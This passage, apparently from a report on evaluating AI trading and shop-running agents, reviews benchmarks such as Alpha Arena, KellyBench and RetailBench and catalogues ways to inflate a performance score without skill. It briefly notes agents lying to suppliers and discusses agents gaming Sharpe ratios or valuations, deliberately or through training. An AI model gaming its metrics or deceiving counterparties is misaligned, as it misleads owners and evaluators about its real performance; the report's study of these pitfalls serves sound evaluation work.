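The last row is about 11 years rather than 16 because 95% confidence that the ratio is above zero requires a t-statistic of only 1.645. Crashes lengthen the required test by almost a third when the ratio is 2, but by only 7% when it is 0.5.

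The correction works only if the record contains a crash. Before an agent's first crash, its returns will look normal, and the formula will underestimate how long the record needs to be. An agent can also raise its Sharpe ratio without skill, and the formula does not detect this.

### Alpha Arena

Nof1, an American AI research company, runs Alpha Arena, in which language models trade real money without human help. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, contracts that track a cryptocurrency's price, and could borrow up to 20 times their stake. The season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Qwen3-Max gained 22.3%, DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9% and the other four models lost between 31% and 63%.

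Published figures for the four losers differ. Sina puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss at 31%, while the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies 42%. Both sources list the same top two models and place GPT-5 last.

An agent would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2 after 17 days. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) tested the role of luck by simulating a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. On 27 October, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. Random trading did as well as the leader about 10% of the time. With six models in the contest, the chance that at least one would get that lucky was higher. DeepSeek and Qwen lost most of their gains in the following week.

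Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* warns that "early successes may be the result of luck" and lists the small samples and short test among the season's flaws. Nof1 did not claim that the season identified the best trader.

Season 1.5 started on 20 November 2025 and ended in early December. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares under four sets of rules, including one that set strict limits on losses and one that let the models see their rivals' rankings. Each model had $10,000 under each set of rules, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. Only six accounts made money, and the 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money.

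Grok 4.20 did best, with a gain of 12.1% across its four accounts. Its best account gained 34.6%, and the other three averaged 4.6%. The 32 accounts are much weaker evidence than 32 independent tests, because they all traded the same few shares in the same weeks. Sina also cites a comparison of 11 such contests, in which the median model made money in only two. This comparison is better evidence about trading agents in general than the winner's result in either season.

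### StockBench

Alpha Arena gave each model one account per set of rules. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran each model three times and averaged the results. Its 13 models each started with $100,000 and traded 20 large US stocks in a replay of the 82 trading days from 3 March to 30 June 2025. The baseline bought equal amounts of all 20 stocks and held them.

The ranking combines three measures: the return, the largest fall from a peak, and the Sortino ratio, which resembles the Sharpe ratio but counts only losses as risk. Eleven models ranked above the comparator, but only eight earned more than its 0.4% return. Kimi-K2 ranked first with a return of 1.9%, although the highest return was 2.5%.

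These gaps are small next to the differences between runs. Kimi-K2's return had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its average is about −2.3% to +6.1%. This range includes the returns of the comparator and of every other model except GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 2.8%.

The interval covers only the randomness in the model, because all three runs went through the same four months. Chen and colleagues also changed the number of stocks for two of the models, which shows how much the conditions matter:

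| Number of stocks | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.6% | −5.7% | 1.1 points |
| 10 | +3.2% | +2.5% | 0.7 points |
| 20 | +1.9% | −0.4% | 2.3 points |
| 30 | −0.5% | −0.9% | 0.4 points |

Going from five stocks to ten improved both models' returns by about eight points, far more than the difference between the models. Kimi-K2 did better on all four lists, though the lists cover the same months and probably share many stocks.

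### Nine futures for the same agents

A test on past prices can draw on only one history. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses nine artificial futures, each following a different crisis. All nine start from the real market of July 2026 and run to the end of 2035. A team of AI agents proposed the scenarios, and a program filled in daily prices between the planned turning points.

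Luo and colleagues tested two trading programs, AlphaCrafter and FactorMiner, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. All four combinations traded the same 15 investments, including share indices, commodities and cryptocurrencies, and could change their holdings every ten trading days. The comparison portfolio was reset to equal amounts of all 15 on the same days. The table shows the total returns.

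| Crisis | AlphaCrafter, Terra | AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | FactorMiner, Terra | FactorMiner, DeepSeek | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical conflict | +34.9% | +57.5% | +53.4% | +34.9% | +66.6% |
| Split in technology | +43.4% | +49.9% | +87.8% | +41.4% | +77.0% |
| Nuclear escalation | +38.6% | +62.4% | +96.8% | +13.8% | +54.7% |
| Government debt | +5.8% | +25.1% | +8.8% | +20.3% | +25.2% |
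| Currencies | +39.4% | +59.4% | +138.7% | +8.4% | +73.9% |
| Inflation | +72.2% | +67.0% | +77.1% | +85.7% | +103.9% |
| Bank run | +24.7% | +21.2% | +53.5% | +39.8% | +59.5% |
| Energy | +58.4% | +86.3% | +75.0% | +29.6% | +93.2% |
| Pandemic and automation | +48.0% | +15.7% | +109.4% | −6.7% | +78.0% |
| Average | +40.6% | +49.4% | +77.8% | +29.7% | +70.2% |

FactorMiner with Terra ranked first among the agents in five futures and third in the debt crisis. AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek ranked first in three futures and last in two. FactorMiner with DeepSeek ranked first only in the inflation future and last in five others, but it had the highest return of the four agents when Luo and colleagues replayed the real prices of 2020 to 2026. The agents had learned from that same history, so the replay was a poor guide to future performance.

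The equal-weight rule beat 31 of the 36 agent runs, but a rule that bought equal amounts once and never traded again beat only 3. Luo and colleagues warn that their way of generating prices may favour regular rebalancing, so the equal-weight rule may be harder to beat here than in real markets.

Each pair ran only once per future, so the table can't show how much of the variation came from the agents' own randomness. StockBench repeated its runs but used only one market history, so it can't show how much results depend on the market. The nine futures are also stress scenarios without probabilities, so an average across them is not a forecast.

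One agent also made a good return after the mechanism under test had failed. In the energy crisis, AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek gained 86.3% even though it had no trading signals left in its library. Its holdings had drifted towards equal weights, and the comparator gained 93.2%.

### Volatility, drawdown and ruin

Two agents with the same average return can expose their owners to different risks. Volatility is a convenient measure of risk because it uses every return, but it treats large gains and large losses as equally risky. It also ignores the order of the returns, which matters to an owner who might need the money after a run of losses.

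Drawdown is the fall in account value from a peak to a later low. If an account goes from $1,000 to $1,500, then $900, then $1,300, its maximum drawdown is 40% even though it ends with a 30% gain. An owner who had to withdraw everything at the low would have lost $100. In the pandemic future, FactorMiner with DeepSeek lost only 6.7% overall, but its maximum drawdown was 53.8%. Recovering from a fall that large takes a gain of about 116%.

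Longer tests tend to have larger drawdowns because they leave more time for a bad stretch, so drawdowns are comparable only over equal periods. If the owner can withdraw money, the evaluator should calculate the drawdown from time-weighted growth. Otherwise a $500 withdrawal will look like a $500 loss.

Ruin is a loss so large that the agent can't continue. Its probability is hard to estimate from a few runs. An agent with a 45% chance of ruin in each run would survive five runs in a row about 5% of the time, so five survivals are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

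### An average that few owners would get

Suppose an agent starts each run with $1,000, doubles it in half its runs and loses 95% of it in the other half. It ends each run with either $2,000 or $50. The arithmetic mean is $1,025, a gain of 2.5%. The geometric mean is the square root of 2,000 × 50, or about $316.

As with the vending machines, the arithmetic mean suits an owner who can spread money across many agents. If an owner instead puts everything into one agent and reinvests the result, one good run and one bad run turn $1,000 into $100, in either order. Each further pair loses 90% of what remains.

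The growth factors are 2 and 0.05, and their geometric mean, 0.316, is the typical growth factor per run for someone who keeps reinvesting. If any run ends at zero, the geometric mean is zero, however good the other runs were.

An owner could still profit from this agent by risking only a small part of their money on each run. The share that maximises long-run growth is about 2.6%, and at that share the owner's money would typically grow by only 0.03% per run.

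### A football season in KellyBench

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can manage this kind of risk. The company General Reasoning set up the agents to bet on matches in a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They had historical data and a computer for building prediction models, and they bet at real bookmakers' odds on 120 matchdays. The paper scales every result to a starting bankroll of £100,000.

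The name comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of a bankroll to bet:

share to bet = (r × p − (1 − p)) ÷ r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound if the bet wins. For a bet that doubles the stake and has a 55% chance of winning, the share to bet is 10%. If that 55% is an overestimate and the true chance is 50%, betting 10% each time shrinks the bankroll by about 0.5% per bet, or 45% over 120 bets.

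Grady and colleagues ran each of five models five times:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

All five models lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny. An agent that bet a penny each time would have lost at most about 0.5%, a smaller loss than any model's average.

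The best run shows how much can depend on a single bet. GPT-5.4 started that run with £220, before scaling, and ended about £75 ahead. One bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa, at odds of ten to one including the stake, made a profit of £77.76.

Grady and colleagues also tested whether the differences between models were larger than chance would produce. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The difference between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.057), even though their averages were almost 44 points apart. All the runs used the same matches, so the test probably overstates how certain the differences are.

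A simulation of 50,000 seasons estimated how often Opus 4.6 might make money. Each simulated season used daily returns drawn from one of the model's five runs, chosen at random. About 33% of the simulated seasons ended in profit. This estimate reflects variation within one real season, so it is a weak guide to a season with different results.

A person with two years of experience building football models gained 5.1% with 39 bets, but their own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. The single season is therefore weak evidence that the human approach is profitable, though it is better evidence that the models' methods were poor. Grady and colleagues consulted people who had worked at betting funds to write a 52-point rubric for the agents' strategies, part of which covers how the agents sized their bets. About 55% of runs that scored 5 or less went bankrupt, compared with about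 8% of those that scored 11 to 18.

### Reporting a result with its uncertainty

A test needs more runs to detect a smaller difference. Suppose two models' returns vary between runs as much as Kimi-K2's did in StockBench, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. To detect a true difference of one point, an evaluator needs about 24 runs of each model, which brings the standard error of the difference down to 1.7 × √(2 ÷ 24), or about half a point. One KellyBench run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, so 24 runs would cost about $48,000. An evaluator should also spend part of a trading test's budget on runs over other periods.

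Publishing an interval or a p-value beside each average takes almost no extra work. Wilson (2026) does this in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* for a contest between human forecasters and AI bots. The humans won by 0.26 points per question, but Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 and describes the lead as not statistically significant. Most rankings of money-managing agents would have listed the humans first without an interval or p-value.

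Evaluators can compare agents much more precisely with the same number of runs by testing every agent under the same conditions and comparing their results within each one. In FORESIGHT-9, AlphaCrafter with Terra earned 29.6 points less than the equal-weight rule on average. Both faced the same nine futures, and the agent trailed by 16 to 35 points in every one, so the standard error of that difference is only 2.3 points. It would have been about 9.9 points if the two had faced separate sets of futures with the same spread of returns. Using the same futures largely cancels out the effect of good and bad markets, as it did in CEO Arena.

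Pairing helps less when the agents respond differently to the same events. The 28-point gap between FactorMiner with Terra and AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek has a standard error of 12.9 points with pairing and 14.7 points without it.

Finally, the averages have to include failed runs. Without its three bankruptcies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average return in KellyBench would rise from −66% to −15%, and it would move from fourth place to third even if the other models' bankruptcies were left out too. Grady and colleagues kept those runs in, but they left two models out of the main results because the models could not complete the season reliably. One of them, Grok 4.20, stopped two of its three runs early after declaring the season over and went bankrupt in the third. The paper reports this openly, but a table row showing how many runs finished would be more useful to an owner considering Grok 4.20.

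## Ways to raise a score without skill

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of methods that raise an agent's score in almost every run without making its owner richer. A shop agent can do this by clearing its shelves just before the last day, or by billing people who ordered nothing. Fund managers have subtler methods, which researchers have studied for decades. AI agents could copy most of these, but there is little evidence so far that any has.

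### Losses that have not happened yet

Suppose an account has a 99% chance each month of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. It has no edge, because its average monthly growth factor is 0.99 × 1.01, or 0.9999. But it has an 89% chance of surviving a year, in which case it gains 12.7%. Its returns don't vary before the crash, so until then its volatility is zero and its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

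A fund can build an account like this by selling options. The buyer of a put option pays a small sum now and receives money if a price falls below a set level, much like insurance. In *KellyBench*, an agent could have done something similar by betting most of its bankroll on heavy favourites.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that a manager with no skill can copy any record of positive excess returns in this way. Suppose the manager has $1 million and wants to beat a safe investment by 10% this year. Leaving out interest, the steps are:

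1. Find an option that pays $1 if a share index falls below a certain level and costs 9.09 cents today.
2. Sell 1.1 million of these options for a total of $100,000.
3. Put the whole $1.1 million in the safe investment, which is exactly enough to pay every buyer.
4. Keep the $1.1 million if the index stays above the level, and lose all of it otherwise.

For a growth factor of x relative to the safe investment, the option has to cost 1 − 1/x. The manager then survives the year with a probability of at least 1/x, which is 91% for x = 1.1. The probability of surviving five years is at least 1 ÷ 1.1⁵, or 62%. If 100 unskilled managers did this independently, about 62 would beat the safe investment by 10% in each of the five years.

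Performance fees don't screen out these managers. Many hedge funds charge about 2% of the fund plus 20% of the excess return. A skilled manager who reliably turns $1 into $1.10 collects 4.2 cents, or 3.8 cents per dollar delivered. The mimic collects 4.2 cents 91% of the time and nothing otherwise. That averages 3.8 cents in fees for an average of $1 delivered, the same rate the skilled manager earns.

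Foster and Young also show that delaying bonuses, making managers invest their own money and penalizing poor results are not enough to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Their later article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can do so from past returns alone. Investors also need to see what the manager holds.

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. The fund told investors that it could earn 1% to 2% a month unless the shares behind its options fell by more than 30%. It seems to have relied partly on selling put options on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

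A company that sells trading agents for a share of the profits would have the same kind of contract as a hedge fund, with the same weakness. No one seems to have published a test of whether agents take hidden risks of this kind. An agent's owner can guard against them more easily than a hedge fund's investors can, because the owner can usually see every position the agent holds and work out what the account would be worth after a sudden 30% fall in prices. In a simulation, the evaluator can include such a fall.

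### Trading gains for a better Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio treats a very good year as risk, so an account can improve its ratio by giving up its largest gains. Suppose two accounts earn these returns above cash over four years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Average | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every gain | 5% | 10% | 15% | 50% | 20% | 17.7% | 1.13 |
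| Gives up gains above 15% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 11.25% | 4.1% | 2.71 |

The second account more than doubles its Sharpe ratio by throwing money away.

Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate the same fault with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the coming year. The analyst buys that half, bets against the rest, and never has a losing year. On US data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy's Sharpe ratio across all industries was only 4.26.

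A manager doesn't have to give up the gains for nothing. A call option gives its buyer the gains above a set price, and the buyer pays for it in advance. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how much selling options could help a fund that holds an index with average growth of 15% and volatility of 15%, when cash earns 5%:

| Strategy | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.631 |
| Also sell calls on 84% of the holding | 0.731 |
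| Also sell calls and puts | 0.743 |
| Best possible use of options | 0.748 |

None of these strategies requires knowing where the index is going. They produce steady, modest profits with an occasional crash, so they have the same fault as the first account above.

A manager can also game the ratio without options by changing how much risk to take partway through the year. Goetzmann and colleagues derive the average excess return to aim for in the rest of the period:

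target = average so far × (1 + 1 ÷ H²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ M²)

H is the Sharpe ratio so far, and M is the highest Sharpe ratio available in the future. The table assumes a volatility of 15% so far and an M of 0.6.

| Average excess return so far | Target for the rest | Volatility this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.3% | 50.5% |
| 6% | 11.5% | 19.2% |
| 14% | 8.0% | 13.3% |

To raise the score, the manager should borrow heavily after a poor start and play safe after a lucky one. If the average so far is negative, the formula no longer applies and the best response is to borrow as much as possible. These changes don't serve the owner, whose best level of risk has stayed the same.

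Trading agents can change the size of their positions at any time, so nearly all of them could use this method. An agent could do so by accident, for instance by selling everything after a good month to protect its profit. Evaluators can check for it by plotting the agent's risk against its return so far. The agents in the 91 test runs changed their holdings a great deal, but they were following the market down and up, so the changes are only weak evidence of gaming.

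### A manipulation-proof measure

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, written with Goetzmann and Spiegel, found that gaming can greatly affect popular measures even when trading costs are high. The paper proposes a replacement. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists the four conditions behind it:

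1. The measure gives each account a single score.
2. The score depends on percentage returns, not on the size of the account.
3. An investor with no special information can't expect a higher score by departing from the comparator, but an investor with such information can.
4. The measure is consistent with standard theory about how markets set prices.

The formula that meets them is:

Θ = ln(average of [(1 + r) ÷ (1 + c)]^(1 − ρ)) ÷ ((1 − ρ) × Δt)

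Here r is the account's return in each period, c is the return on cash, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ sets how much the investor dislikes risk, and researchers usually choose a value between 2 and 4. The result, Θ, is the certain yearly return above cash that the investor would consider as good as the actual record.

Three properties make the formula hard to manipulate. Higher returns always raise the score, so finding a real bargain helps. Each extra gain adds less than the one before it, so borrowing more does not help by itself. Each period also counts separately, so a manager can't raise the score by adjusting risk in response to earlier results.

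For the account above that keeps every gain, with ρ = 3 and returns measured relative to cash, the average is:

(1.05⁻² + 1.10⁻² + 1.15⁻² + 1.50⁻²) ÷ 4 = 0.7335

Its logarithm is −0.310, and dividing that by −2 gives a Θ of 15.5%, compared with 10.4% for the account that gives up its largest gains. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, Θ ranks the two accounts correctly.

The choice of ρ can still decide a ranking. Suppose one account gains 8% in each of two years and another gains 50% and then loses 15%. With ρ = 2, the volatile account scores 8.2% and the steady one 7.7%. With ρ = 4, the volatile account scores 1.3% and the steady one still scores 7.7%. Evaluators should therefore announce ρ before the test.

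The measure also doesn't reflect a loss that has not happened. The account that gains 1% a month scores 11.9% in every year without a crash, and minus infinity in the year it crashes. "Manipulation-proof" means that the account's manager can't expect a higher score on average. A lucky record can still score well, so Foster and Young's result about pay holds even with a better measure.

### Smoothed valuations

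A fund whose investments are rarely traded often reports a value that moves less than the true one. *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (Getmansky, Lo and Makarov, 2004) explains that this understates volatility and raises the Sharpe ratio. It estimates the effect for 908 hedge funds and finds that it varies considerably between types of fund.

Suppose a fund's reported return each month is the average of its true returns for that month and the month before. If the true returns are independent, the reported volatility is the true volatility divided by √2. The average return barely changes, so a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 becomes about 1.41.

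When a fund smooths its returns, a good reported month tends to follow another good one. Getmansky and colleagues use this pattern to estimate the amount of smoothing and calculate a corrected Sharpe ratio. They conclude that smoothing most likely happens because the funds' holdings are hard to price, so a smooth record doesn't prove dishonesty. Some managers may also spread out their losses on purpose, and it isn't always possible to tell the cause from the returns alone.

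Smoothing reported returns can probably raise a manipulation-proof measure, although Rácz writes that it can't. The formula protects against clever trading, but it assumes that valuations are honest. Suppose an account gains 6% in one month and loses 4% in the next, and its manager instead reports a gain of 0.876% in both. The final value is the same. With ρ = 3 and no return on cash, the true returns give a Θ of 7.5% a year and the smoothed returns give 10.5%.

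Rácz also describes a warning sign called the doubt ratio, which estimates how much an investor would have to dislike risk to choose the reported returns:

doubt ratio ≈ 2 × average excess return ÷ variance + 1

The variance is the volatility squared. A fund that earns 1% a month above cash has a doubt ratio of 51 if its monthly volatility is 2%, and 201 if its volatility is 1%. In an earlier study that Rácz cites, 34 of 1,710 hedge funds had ratios above 150, and other statistical tests flagged 80% of those 34 as suspicious. The account with the hidden chance of total loss would have an infinite doubt ratio, so this check could catch it before the crash.

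A shop agent's records can be smooth without any intention to deceive. If an evaluator values unsold stock at the wholesale price, a failing shop's account value barely moves until the agent gives up and sells the stock cheaply. The risk of misleading records is greater if the agent keeps its own books and chooses the values, though there seems to be no evidence yet that an agent has chosen values to improve a risk score. The simplest defence is for someone other than the agent to set the values by a rule fixed in advance.

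### Pushing up the closing price

Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, in *Leaning for the Tape*, found that mutual fund managers raised their reported results at the end of each quarter by buying more of the shares they already held. They bought in the last minutes of trading, which pushed up the prices of those shares. The effect was about 0.5% a year for funds holding large companies and well over 2% for funds holding small ones, whose share prices are easier to move.

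Suppose a fund owns 100,000 shares priced at $10 and has $10,200 in cash. Just before the market closes, it buys 1,000 more shares and moves the price to $10.20.

| | Value of shares | Cash | Account value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | $1,000,000 | $10,200 | $1,010,200 |
| At the close | $1,030,200 | $0 | $1,030,200 |
| Next morning, price back at $10 | $1,010,000 | $0 | $1,010,000 |

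The fund reports an extra gain of about 2% and loses $200. The method raises the final balance, the time-weighted return and any other score that uses the closing value, including the manipulation-proof measure.

The evidence that the managers did this deliberately is strong but indirect. Carhart and colleagues found that the price rises were largest in shares held by funds with the most to gain from a better result, even after accounting for the shares' size and performance.

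A trading agent could raise its score by placing orders that push up the price of its own holdings. With real money, this could happen in a small market, such as the memecoins in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Agents there that rushed into the same coin probably pushed up its price without planning to. This can't happen in a paper account, because pretend orders don't move real prices. In a simulated market, it can happen only if the agent's own orders change the price used to value its holdings.

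To keep an agent from raising its score by pushing up prices just before the test ends, evaluators can value accounts at the average price over the last day or end the test at a moment the agent can't predict. They can also check whether prices fall back the next morning, which would reveal the manipulation.

### Borrowing to delay the owner's payment

Many private equity funds now borrow from a bank before they call for their investors' money, using the investors' promises as security. These loans, called subscription lines of credit, raise the money-weighted return because the investors' money spends less time in the fund.

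Suppose a fund buys a company for $1,000 and sells it for $1,500 three years later. If the fund borrows the $1,000 for the first year at 6% interest, its investors pay $1,060 at the end of that year.

| | Investors pay at the start | Fund borrows for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' profit | $500 | $440 |
| Money returned per dollar paid in | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| Money-weighted return | 14.5% a year | 19.0% a year |
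| Public market equivalent, index up 5% a year | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Public market equivalent, index up 10% a year | 1.13 | 1.17 |

The investors have earned $60 less, but the return is 4.5 points higher. The public market equivalent is harder to inflate, but it also improves if the index grows faster than the loan accrues interest.

Real loans are usually shorter, and the evidence on their effect is mixed. Institutional Investor's *The Private Equity Tool Distorting Returns* reports a simulation in which loans of up to six months raised the median fund's return by 0.20 points and the average by 0.47. According to Callan, an investment consultancy, the average US buyout fund has returned less money per dollar over the last ten years while its money-weighted return has mostly risen. Loans that inflate returns would produce this pattern, but other changes could too. Institutional Investor's *Private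 Equity Returns Are Being Distorted by Loans Research Finds* reports that analysts at the data company PitchBook found no evidence of distortion in recent funds.

Managers probably also borrow for different reasons. *Private Equity Fund Debt* (2025) distinguishes those who borrow briefly, to simplify their requests to investors for money, from those who may borrow for long periods to improve their apparent performance.

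MSCI's *Inflating Returns with Subscription Lines of Credit* notes that the effect is largest early in a fund's life, when the delay is a large part of the record. This matters for agents because most tests of them are short. If an agent earned 10% over three months and delayed the owner's payment by two months, its return would be 10% a month instead of 3.2%, ignoring interest.

Only an agent that controls when it receives money can do this, such as one drawing on an amount its owner has committed. It could use supplier credit as well as bank loans, and paying suppliers late is a normal part of business. No test of agents seems to use a money-weighted return as its main score yet, so agents have had no reason to game it. An evaluator who adopts one should count the owner's money from the day the agent borrows. In the example, this would give 12.5% a year, lower than 14.5% because of the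 interest. Publishing the money returned per dollar paid in would also expose the problem.

### Taking more risk when behind

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money tends to go to the funds at the top of the year's ranking. A manager who is far behind in July therefore has little to lose by gambling. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested this with 334 growth-oriented mutual funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility afterward more than funds that were ahead.

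An agent that is behind can improve its chance of catching up by taking more risk. Suppose it trails the leader by 10 percentage points, neither has any skill, and the leader moves its money into cash. If the agent's volatility over the remaining time is 5%, it needs a gain of two standard deviations to catch up, which happens about 2% of the time. If it raises its volatility to 20%, the chance is about 31%. The extra risk doesn't improve its average result, and the owner bears the larger losses.

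A ranking can favour risk even if no agent changes its behaviour in response to it. Suppose ten agents have no skill, nine with a volatility of 5% and one with 25%. The risky agent will come first about 38% of the time, and last just as often. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) similarly argues that a forecaster who wants the best chance of winning a prediction contest should bet heavily on a few events that affect many questions, or against the other forecasters, instead of reporting honest beliefs.

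Some trading agents already receive the information that tempted fund managers. *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* (2025) includes a prompt that gives each agent its rank, last month's return, the top three agents' results and its distance from the top. Alpha Arena also showed models their rivals' rankings under one set of rules, but for only eight accounts.

The experiments closest to this question have mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models each play a slot machine 1,600 times under each type of betting. Instructions to set a goal or maximise rewards increased bankruptcies and total bets more than information about the odds did. This is relevant because benchmarks usually tell agents to make as much money as possible, although the models in this experiment had no rivals.

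*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models became more cautious when they had few chips left in a betting game, though Google's Gemini hardly changed its behaviour. The result counts against the idea that models naturally gamble when they are losing. However, running low on chips is different from trailing in a ranking, since a player with few chips can still be ahead of everyone else.

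The effect of deadlines on trading is unclear. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), 24 agents from six models traded with one another for 30 periods. In one market where a bubble formed, trading increased near the end, as it does in experiments with people. Overall, the agents traded close to the asset's underlying value, and there were no extreme winners or losers.

None of these studies shows an agent taking more risk because it was behind in a ranking. An evaluator could test this by copying a simulated account halfway through the year and telling some copies they rank first and others they rank last. If the second group takes larger positions, the ranking is the cause. Until someone runs this test, the safest choice is not to show agents their rank. Evaluators can also reduce the reward for gambling by ranking agents on their average over many runs.

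### Choice, training or a fault in the metric

An agent might game a score deliberately, learn during training to game it without planning to, or benefit from a metric that favours its ordinary behaviour. Foster and Young argue that investors lose the same amount whether a manager is a fraud or honestly mistakes luck for skill. But the cause matters to a test designer, because each one needs a different remedy.

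Rules and monitoring are the obvious response to deliberate gaming, which is plausible because some agents in the vending tests lied to suppliers to increase their balances. But lying to make money is different from giving up the owner's money for a better score, and none of the six methods described here is a clear example of the second.

Training could produce the same behaviour unintentionally. If a developer trains a trading agent on simulated months and rewards it for each profitable one, the strategy with the 1-in-100 chance of total loss earns the reward 99% of the time. Rewarding the amount of money made would be better, because the strategy's average reward would then be slightly negative. But in 50 training months, there is a 61% chance that the crash never happens and the agent sees only gains. The developer would need to use many more months or add crashes on purpose. No study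 seems to have looked for this in agents that manage money.

Watching an agent more closely won't help if the metric is at fault. A shop with smooth stock values and a naturally risky agent in a ranking of ten both score higher without changing what they do, so the evaluator has to change the valuation rule or the score.

To separate these causes, an evaluator could run copies of the same agent on the same task, telling some that they will be scored on the Sharpe ratio and others that they will be scored on the final balance. If only the first group gives up its largest gains, it is responding to the announced score. If both groups do, the behaviour probably comes from training or from the agent's instructions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found that the software around the model, including its settings and rules, determined how the agents behaved, so an owner's instructions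 can also cause the gaming, for example by telling an agent never to report a losing month.

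## Choosing which results count

A published performance record can mislead even if every figure in it is true. Whoever publishes it can run an agent many times and show only the best run, pick the months in which a strategy did well, or leave out the accounts that failed. Fund managers have done this for decades, and agents make it easier, because a developer can often produce another year's record in a few hours.

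### The best of five runs

Suppose an agent's final balances in a simulated shop follow a normal distribution, with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000. A developer who runs it five times and publishes the average will report about $10,000. A developer who publishes only the best run will report about $12,300, because the highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The gap grows with the number of runs:

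| Runs | Expected best balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $11,690 |
| 5 | $12,330 |
| 10 | $13,080 |
| 20 | $13,730 |
| 100 | $15,020 |

If one developer can afford 20 runs and another only five, identical agents will appear to be $1,400 apart.

Publishing the best run also favours erratic agents. An agent that averages $9,000, with a standard deviation of $4,000, has an expected best of about $13,700 over five runs. It would outrank the steadier agent, although an owner who used it for a single year would end up with $1,000 less on average.

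A reader who knows the spread of the runs can roughly undo the inflation, but only if they also know how many runs there were. In this example, $12,300 minus 1.16 × $2,000 is about $10,000.

### RetailBench

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, starting with 30,000 in the simulation's currency. They tried up to three ways of prompting each model. For each model, they published the one run that stayed in business longest, breaking ties by final net worth and then by total sales.

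| Model | Days in business | Final net worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 |
| Qwen3.5 | 71 | 1,183 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 |
| Fixed rules with inside information | 180 | 131,510 |

They summarise each model by its strongest run because results vary widely between runs, and they state that this does not measure average performance. But wide variation also makes the best run misleading, since the expected gap between the best run and the average is proportional to the spread.

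An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, shows how large the effect can be. There, Zhang and colleagues printed both the average and the longest survival for older models. These are the figures, in days, for two of them:

| Way of prompting | GLM-4.6, average | Kimi-K2, average | GLM-4.6, best | Kimi-K2, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Act | 48.3 | 48.7 | 55 | 51 |
| Reflection after each step | 51.7 | 51.7 | 57 | 53 |
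| Reflection after each day | 55.0 | 58.3 | 62 | 71 |
| Evolving Strategy & Execution | 52.4 | 54.3 | 58 | 58 |

Ranked by average result, Kimi-K2 leads in three rows and ties in one. Ranked by best runs, it leads in only one row and GLM-4.6 leads in two. The March paper also proposed the prompting method in the last row. Across three models, agents using that method lasted 3.4 days longer on average than agents using daily reflection, but the two methods tie on best runs.

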